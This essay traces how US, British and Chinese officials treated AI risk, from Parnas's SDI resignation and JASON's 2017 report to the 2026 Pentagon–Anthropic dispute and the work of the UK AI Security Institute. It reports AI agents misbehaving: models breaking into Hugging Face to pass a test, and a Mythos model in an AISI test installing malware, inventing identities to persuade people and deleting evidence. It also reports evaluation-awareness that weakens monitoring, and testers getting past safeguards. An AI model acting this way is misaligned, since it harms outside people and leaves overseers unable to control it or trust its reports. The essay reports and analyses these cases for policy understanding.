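CPSR had made a similar case about AI in 1984, but Parnas's argument was more detailed, and he had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. He held secret clearances and had helped to develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber. He wrote that he had never objected to defence work, which made it hard for officials to attribute his conclusion to pacifism. He also gave up a panel position that paid $1,000 a day. His was the first known resignation by a scientist hired by the missile-defence office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

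Parnas's resignation brought the argument to a wider audience. *Statement on SDI* (1985) reproduces a passage from *Science* magazine reporting that the resignation had "brought to light a controversy" among computer scientists. CPSR circulated his essays and regarded him as an ally inside the establishment, though he did not share all of its objections. Offutt's concession was also a response to Parnas.

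Parnas's standing did not settle the dispute, because other respected experts disagreed with him. Charles Seitz, a fellow panellist from the California Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. Parnas had told Offutt that the office would have no trouble finding experts on its side. He suspected that money affected their judgement. In his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that at the first meetings he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone".

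In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas said he had expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised when he did not. By then he no longer wanted work from the US military, because he had stopped believing that it made the world safer. But he had formed his view of the software while he was still willing to work for the Pentagon, so someone who first heard of him in 1987 would have been wrong to discount it as a peace campaigner's opinion.

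### Hawking, Musk and the JASON panel

Research on expert systems had stalled by the 1990s. Around 2010, researchers began to succeed with deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple connected units and learn from examples. Some people outside the field now worried about what would happen if AI research achieved its aims. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter about the benefits and pitfalls of AI.

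The following year the Pentagon's research office asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, to assess progress towards AGI. The office was mainly interested in what AGI could do for the military. Like DARPA in 1983, it complained that intelligent machines worked in tidy settings but struggled in unpredictable ones. But one of its four questions was about the open letter. The office asked whether people could trust such systems to perform correctly, and whether anyone could verify that they would.

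JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017) said that most computer scientists regarded the claimed existential threats as "at best uninformed". JASON's scientists reasoned that these threats came from AGI, a small research area that showed no sign of the progress seen elsewhere in AI. Deep learning was advancing quickly, but one task at a time, and they expected it to contribute only modestly to general intelligence.

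JASON supported this with the history of games. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, a New York Times article suggested that a computer victory over a human champion at Go would show that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat a world champion by combining neural networks with a fast search through possible moves. JASON did not consider this a breakthrough in general thinking. Observers had assumed that winning at Go would require general intelligence, but programmers had found a way to win without it.

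JASON also thought the word "autonomy" was misleading the public, because it can mean either choosing one's own goals, as people do, or following complicated rules without supervision. Military drones and robots could follow such rules to some extent, but JASON held that this was not even a small step towards choosing their own goals. It quoted the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, which had found that no machine had lasting goals of its own and that none was likely to in the near future.

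This was a reasonable account of AI in 2016, but it did not fully answer the warnings. Hawking had described what full artificial intelligence could do without saying when it might arrive. The AI100 researchers denied that AI was an "imminent" threat and looked only as far as 2030. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. The two sides disagreed more about whether a distant danger deserved attention now. JASON gave no probability or date that could have helped an official decide, and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest.

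The scientists cited no survey to support their claim about what "most computer scientists" believed. Over three days, they had heard from 17 people, mostly academics and managers of government research. The speakers included Stuart Russell, who discussed the prospects for general intelligence, but not Bostrom, Hawking or Musk.

JASON's conclusion became firmer as others repeated it. JASON had seen "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. Steven Aftergood, who reported on government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, summarised this to mean that sentient machines were a long way off and might remain fiction for ever. Motherboard then ran a headline saying that AI would not threaten humanity at all. One computing expert it interviewed went further and compared AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon.

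It is hard to tell how much difference the advice made. The Pentagon told Motherboard that it carefully considered all such reports. Aftergood described them as a "reality check" for officials and said they were often influential but had no power to set policy.

### What later progress overturned

JASON was wrong about deep learning. It described the belief in ever larger networks and ever more data as a "dogma" and expected its more dogmatic parts to lose favour, but AI companies acted on that belief and built the general-purpose deep neural networks that most warnings now concern. JASON did leave room for some of this progress. It noted that no computer could look at a photograph of an accordion player in the street and say whether a passer-by would leave a tip, but thought a large enough set of data about human behaviour might change that. Present-day models can discuss such a picture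 easily.

JASON's distinction between two meanings of autonomy has not held up well either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not chosen their own goal, because people had set the test they were trying to pass. But they were not following anyone's rules when they attacked another company. The distinction did not cover machines that pursue a human goal by harmful means of their own choosing, which are the subject of much of the present concern about loss of control.

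JASON dismissed Hawking and Musk's warnings about extinction on the grounds that the successful part of AI had little to do with the dangerous part. That claim has turned out to be wrong, though this doesn't prove that Hawking and Musk were right.

JASON's scientists had some reason even then to doubt their judgement that AGI was unlikely for many years. They called the successes of neural networks since 2010 "unforeseen" and noted that AI researchers had long neglected the approach. Further progress could surprise experts again. In the terms American intelligence analysts use, JASON could have called AGI unlikely for many years while stating low confidence in that judgement.

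### Risks the military already accepted

JASON treated the unreliability of AI as a serious problem and used a photograph of a panda to show how a neural network can fail. A network identified the panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After researchers changed the image too slightly for a person to notice, the network called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON explained that a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that it learns in training, so nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. A company might tolerate an occasional mistake of this kind, but in a weapon it could kill the wrong people.

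Parnas had made a similar point about ordinary software, which has too many states for anyone to test. CPSR's leaders had come even closer when they warned that AI may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. JASON's official advice to the Pentagon now included an objection that activists had raised in 1984. But CPSR's leaders wanted to keep AI away from the most dangerous decisions, while JASON expected it to be part of most future military systems and wanted the Pentagon to pay for better engineering and testing. In answer to the question about the open letter, the scientists said that methods for verifying AI were still "immature".

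Autonomous weapons were also a familiar problem by then. JASON described a South Korean robot sentry that can challenge people for a password and shoot those who do not give it. Tegmark wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race in such weapons. The US Air Force commissioned RAND to study the ethics of military AI. The Air Force wanted to know how to reduce the risks without losing the benefits, and whether China or Russia could exploit American restraint. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues did the research in 2017 and 2018. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), their report, sorted the risks into ethical, operational and strategic ones. They also asked members of the public whether autonomous weapons would make war more likely.

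Both the military and its critics had worried about escalation since the 1980s. DARPA's commanders were uneasy about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, and CPSR warned in its early publicity that a computer failure could start a nuclear war by accident. Officials could consider this danger without taking a view on superintelligence, because an ordinary machine could cause it by misclassifying an enemy's move.

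These risks were easier to accept because they came from equipment the armed forces were buying or already using. By November 2019 the US military had used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Testers could look for faults and learn from real failures. CNA (2020), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, cited a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. It also warned that small changes to an image or a sound could make AI fail with "possibly catastrophic consequences", and called this an unsolved problem.

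CNA's analysts had to illustrate their definition of AGI with a fictional example, HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This does not show that they thought AGI absurd. But an official who asked for an example of the danger could be shown a real car crash for existing AI and only a film for AGI.

A few people in defence and intelligence were nevertheless looking further ahead. The Pentagon's research office had asked JASON about the open letter. In 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center completed a study of AI and national security for Jason Matheny, then a senior official at IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and knew the arguments about existential risk at first hand. He could commission research on AI, but he had no authority over how the armed forces used AI.

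## How did Washington treat AI risk from 2023 to early 2026?

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that treated a model's ability to escape human control as a security problem. ChatGPT had come out eleven months earlier, and officials could now try the technology themselves. Officials under both Biden and Donald Trump kept worrying about AI that helps people build weapons or break into computers. Loss of control appeared much less consistently in their documents.

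### Biden's order of October 2023

The text of Biden's order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. Its sharper warning is in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control or oversight through deception.

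The order's definition includes the ability to evade control by deception, which is loss of control described as something testers can look for. The order does not mention human extinction. The definition also covers models whose developers have added safeguards and models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous. That was sensible, because people often find ways round safeguards.

The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a release.

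### An extinction warning and a Senate framework

The State Department had hired Gladstone AI, a small company, to study the dangers of advanced AI. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* described its findings in March 2024. Gladstone warned that AI could, in the worst case, threaten humanity with extinction, and compared the effect of AGI on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons. It sorted the dangers into weaponisation and loss of control, and proposed a legal limit on the computing power companies could use to train a model.

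Headlines correctly called the Gladstone report government-commissioned, but a reader could easily take it for the government's opinion. The report expressed Gladstone's own views, and the government did not adopt Gladstone's proposed limit.

Five weeks later, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King offered a narrower plan. In a press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney spoke of enormous risks to national security and "our humanity at large", but he went on to describe only the misuse of AI by foreign adversaries and other bad actors. The senators named four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear.

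AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the proposal, which used the threshold of 10^26 calculations from Biden's order. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were and report big purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training, protect the model from theft and build in safeguards. They would also need a licence to release it, which might allow open release for a low-risk model but only release to vetted customers for a riskier one. The senators left open whether the licences should come from the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency or a committee of several agencies.

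The framework was much stricter than Biden's order, but examiners would have considered only the four named risks when deciding on a licence. A model that hid its actions from its own operators would still have got a licence if its safeguards against those four risks were good enough. The oversight body would also have studied new risks and reported them to Congress, so loss of control could have been added later.

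The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, pointed out this omission in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators for addressing extreme risks at all and asked them to add the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable autonomous systems, which it argued could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

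The senators probably chose their four risks partly because the government already had people who worked on them. They wanted agencies to lend experts in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security to the oversight body. No agency had a comparable staff working on loss of control. Britain's risk register had a similar problem.

### NSM-25 and the first official tests

In October 2024, Biden issued a directive to the security agencies, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It covers both misuse and accidents, and its definition of "AI safety" includes reducing harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models".

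Under NSM-25, the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Department of Commerce, was to test at least two leading models for these concerns before their release. Its staff would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. They would also check whether it could automate the development of other models with such abilities, which is close to recursive self-improvement.

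Other agencies were to do the classified testing. The NSA would test whether models could assist with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy would test their knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. This division suited dangers that an existing agency already understood well. Testing for autonomy stayed with the AI Safety Institute, which could test a company's models only if the company agreed.

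Biden's officials were also worried about the government's own use of AI. NSM-25 lists nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, invasion of privacy, discrimination, and operators who do not understand a system's limits, but it does not mention extinction. It required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses and called for a list of forbidden uses.

Biden's officials also warned that the United States could lose ground to its competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". Trump's Pentagon later made a much stronger version of this argument.

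Most of the testing deadlines fell after Trump replaced Biden as president on 20 January 2025. The NSA had 120 days to prepare, until 21 February, and the AI Safety Institute had 180 days to examine its two models, until 22 April.

### From safety to security

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Days later he issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The new policy was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. NSM-25 came under the review because Biden had issued it to carry out part of the 2023 order, but it remained in effect until a new memorandum replaced it in 2026.

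Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but he objected more to heavy regulation, which he thought would protect established companies and hold back a promising industry.

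In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff kept their role as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Lutnick told them to concentrate on risks they could demonstrate, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. All three had been on NSM-25's list for the institute, along with "system autonomy", which Lutnick did not mention.

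So concern about misuse survived the change of president almost intact, under the name of security. This made political sense because an official who disliked the word "safety", perhaps because it suggested regulation or policing of speech, could still want to know whether a model would help a terrorist.

Loss of control was still an acceptable concern if it was about whether an AI system would work as instructed. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was mostly about building AI faster. But it also called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, because their unpredictability made them hard to use in defence. Parnas had made the same objection to software, and JASON had made it to neural networks.

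### Congress names loss of control

Some members of Congress were more direct. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which named loss of control as a danger. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human oversight and for ways an enemy could turn it into a weapon.

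The bill filled the gap MIRI had found in the 2024 framework, and again it had sponsors from both parties. It shows that a senator could worry openly about loss of control even after Vance's speech. But two senators can introduce almost any bill, so it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believed.

The annual defence act, which became law in December 2025, is better evidence because both chambers passed it. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The committee was to consider systems more capable than any that existed, including AGI, and to propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern them. JASON had advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI research, but the act legally required senior officials to plan for AGI. Congress was at least as interested in what AGI could do for the American or Chinese military as in what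 could go wrong.

### The Pentagon chooses speed

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy with a different priority. It describes military AI as a race, and in it Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment, a term from AI safety research, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth's sentence was a concession that the problem is real and unsolved, but he judged falling behind to be the greater danger.

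The strategy orders that new models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting and hiring rules. One of his seven lead projects would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps that end in a strike.

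There is a good argument for adopting AI quickly where mistakes are easy to correct. If an AI system writes a poor supply report, someone can fix it, and the department learns more from using the system than from another year of study. A commander facing an enemy with better AI would also take little comfort in the American version having passed more tests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had complained that the department used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

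The argument is much weaker where a mistake is hard to reverse. Parnas's objection to missile defence, that nobody could fix the software in time, also applies to an agent that helps to choose targets. Hegseth did not distinguish these cases or estimate either risk. His memorandum requires monthly reports on how quickly units adopt AI, but not on how often a system pursues the wrong goal. The Pentagon's leaders would therefore soon know if they were moving too slowly, but might learn much later that alignment was worse than they had assumed.

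Hegseth also changed what the department meant by responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He gave the department 180 days to make every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", a term that Anthropic's contract did not include.

### The threat assessment of March 2026

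Two months later, American intelligence agencies raised loss of control themselves. Their Annual Threat Assessment called it essential that humans keep control of machines and of how AI is used (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It said military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. This is in tension with Hegseth's 30-day target.

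Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was blunter when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She began by saying she was giving the agencies' assessment, not her own opinion.

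Still, neither she nor the written assessment gave a likelihood for this danger or a level of confidence, both of which ICD 203 would lead a reader to expect in a forecast. Calling human control "essential" is advice, and a senator could not tell from it whether the agencies thought loss of control was likely or remote. There was more evidence of misuse. Gabbard described how, in August 2025, hackers had used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions.

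Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the US intelligence assessment left out disinformation, one of the harms Biden had listed in 2023. The headline slightly overstated AI's prominence. The assessment's "top concerns" for the American homeland are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, rivalry between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI comes after the Arctic, and the AI section is as much about competition from China as about danger. The assessment covers mainly the next year, which leaves little room for a risk that may grow over a decade.

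### Anthropic's two limits

By the time Gabbard spoke, the Pentagon had formally declared Anthropic, an American AI company, a risk to national security. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and talks broke down.

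On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that keeping Claude in military systems posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the department.

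Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by risk. Anthropic worried about what the government might do with AI and about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worried that a private company could decide what military equipment would do. Soldiers who have planned an operation around a system need it to work, and a supplier that can design the system to refuse a task has some power over the operation.

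Anthropic said the disagreement covered two uses, but Michael's description of the restrictions extended it to much of the department's ordinary work. In a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain if not weapons developers.

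The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to the same article. Critics can fairly ask how dangerous the Pentagon really thought Claude was. But the Pentagon could answer that Claude would be hard to replace in the middle of a war, and that it was worried about exactly this dependence.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on 27 August 2026 that a company openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech.

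Lin did not force the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the government may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but it may not use its wider powers to punish the supplier, for instance by stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of this law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it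 had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. But the majority held that the law applies regardless of a supplier's motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

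Katsas's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In 2024 four senators wanted to require safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Such safeguards also change what a model will do, so they might count as manipulation too. The Pentagon would still have to find that they posed a significant risk and that only exclusion would address it. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to object to a model that refuses to help terrorists, but developers would be relying on the department's judgement.

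Seventeen former national security officials similarly argued in a brief on 20 October that no company could promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could blacklist it over any safeguard it disliked. They also objected that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he formally made it and had supplied the reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes the brief. The signatories included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The group had served under presidents of both parties, though its best-known members worked for Democrats.

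Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against the company. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in November and pointed to Anthropic's statements about the threats advanced models pose to the world. If a product is as dangerous as its maker says, a government has some reason to want control of it, but Anthropic could cite the same danger as its reason for setting limits.

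### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

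The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling against the other designation still stands. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply chain risk.

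### Which risks officials accepted, and when

The table compares five of the main documents. It leaves out Gladstone's report, the only one of these works to warn of human extinction, because that report did not state the government's position.

| Risk | 2023 order | 2024 Senate framework | NSM-25 | 2026 Pentagon strategy | 2026 threat assessment | When officials accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
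| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only use by enemies | Yes | Early, under both presidents |
| Falling behind rivals | Briefly | Briefly | Yes | Main concern | Yes | Early, with more weight from 2025 |
| Accidents and malfunctions | Yes | No | Yes | Accepts more of them | Briefly | Early |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Early, then mostly dropped in 2025 |
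| Loss of control | As an ability of models | No | As something to test for | As "imperfect alignment" | Briefly | Late and only in part |
| Suppliers' limits on military use | No | No | No | Yes | No | Late, in 2026 |
| Human extinction | No | No | No | No | No | Not by March 2026 |

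## How do Britain and China differ from the United States?

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit on AI safety began at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, the United States and China, signed a declaration there, along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, and that one cause could be a loss of human control. Britain went on to build an institution that tests for loss of control, while China has mostly addressed it in guidance, diplomacy and Party journals.

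### Britain hires its own testers

Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce under Ian Hogarth. Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak had put in charge of checking whether warnings about AI were right, had himself called that April for a slower race towards what he termed "God-like AI". Critics thought the institute would slow innovation or duplicate work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

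The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said its staff would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. AISI's staff also continued to test for autonomy, which Lutnick left out when he made a similar change in Washington four months later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the subjects they work on, along with cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, safeguards, and influence on people.

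By then they had studied more than 30 leading systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The testers remove many of the restrictions in a model's public version and give it hard tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Loss of control is harder to test for because nobody can safely stage a real one. Testers can only look for abilities and habits it would involve, such as working for long periods without help or hiding what the model has done.

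AISI's staff also try to break models' safeguards. They got past those of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents these results as information for decision makers and says that AISI's report does not aim to recommend policy. AISI also cannot ban a model. These limits probably helped it survive a change of government, because a minister who dislikes regulation can still use its findings. But they also mean that someone else in government has to decide what to do about a bad result.

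One of AISI's tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. Staff had given AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. Eastern Eye appears to describe the same incident, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

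AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its staff tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). They were able to resume most of their work by October. The incident was embarrassing for a body that advises others on safety, but it also gave British officials first-hand evidence, so they did not have to rely on the word of a company or a campaigner.

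### Models become harder to monitor

Developers cannot guarantee that an AI agent will behave as they intend, so they also try to catch it when it doesn't. They often have a second AI model read the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes out as it plans, or both, and block anything harmful. This works only if the agent's actions and reasoning reveal what it is really doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell this.

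For *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. The paper forecast that oversight would get harder unless somebody intervened. By 2 December, test results were available to compare with that forecast. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

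AI models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test gives officials weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

"Alignment is not solved", AISI's staff wrote in the same account, and they concluded that people needed better ways to monitor the systems. Hegseth had conceded as much about alignment in January but decided that the American armed forces should move faster anyway.

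AISI also depends on American companies and officials for access to new models. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September 2026. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its results on Mythos 5.2 show that Anthropic had not excluded it permanently. But when a British minister needs an independent opinion on the newest model, AISI may not have one.

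### The head of MI5 disclaims Hollywood

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised the risk of losing control of AI in his annual threat speech on 16 October 2025. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) was mainly about how terrorism and hostile states had changed the agency's work. McCallum first described how people were already misusing AI. Terrorists used it for propaganda and to scout targets, and states used it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then turned to future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

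McCallum said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, and that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent reported that British spies had already begun work on the problem.

The disclaimer let the head of MI5 raise the danger without seeming to side with people who exaggerate it. He asked listeners to accept only that MI5 should be thinking about it. But they could not tell how likely he thought it was, and Gabbard's statement to the Senate five months later had the same weakness. Although the head of MI5 took loss of control seriously, the Cabinet Office still did not score it in the National Risk Register.

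### Chinese officials name loss of control

Chinese official documents have been more explicit. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. One future risk it lists is AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The authorities released a third edition on 14 September 2026, with an updated classification of risks and advice on safeguards, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). The national emergency plan, which the government revised in February 2025, also covers AI safety. On 3 November 2026 the state's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

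The day after the third edition appeared, reporters asked the foreign ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. One of the researchers, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" but did not endorse the talk of extinction. In a Straits Times column published the same day, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China had rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering", and that Beijing's more immediate worry was people using AI to tear society apart.

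Writers for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, have gone further. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the journal's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言) on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened, and compared the models to a student who breaks out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

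The printed journal carried a stronger statement on 16 November, in Qing Yuan's (青原) essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival, according to the essay. None of the main American documents from 2023 to early 2026 mentioned extinction.

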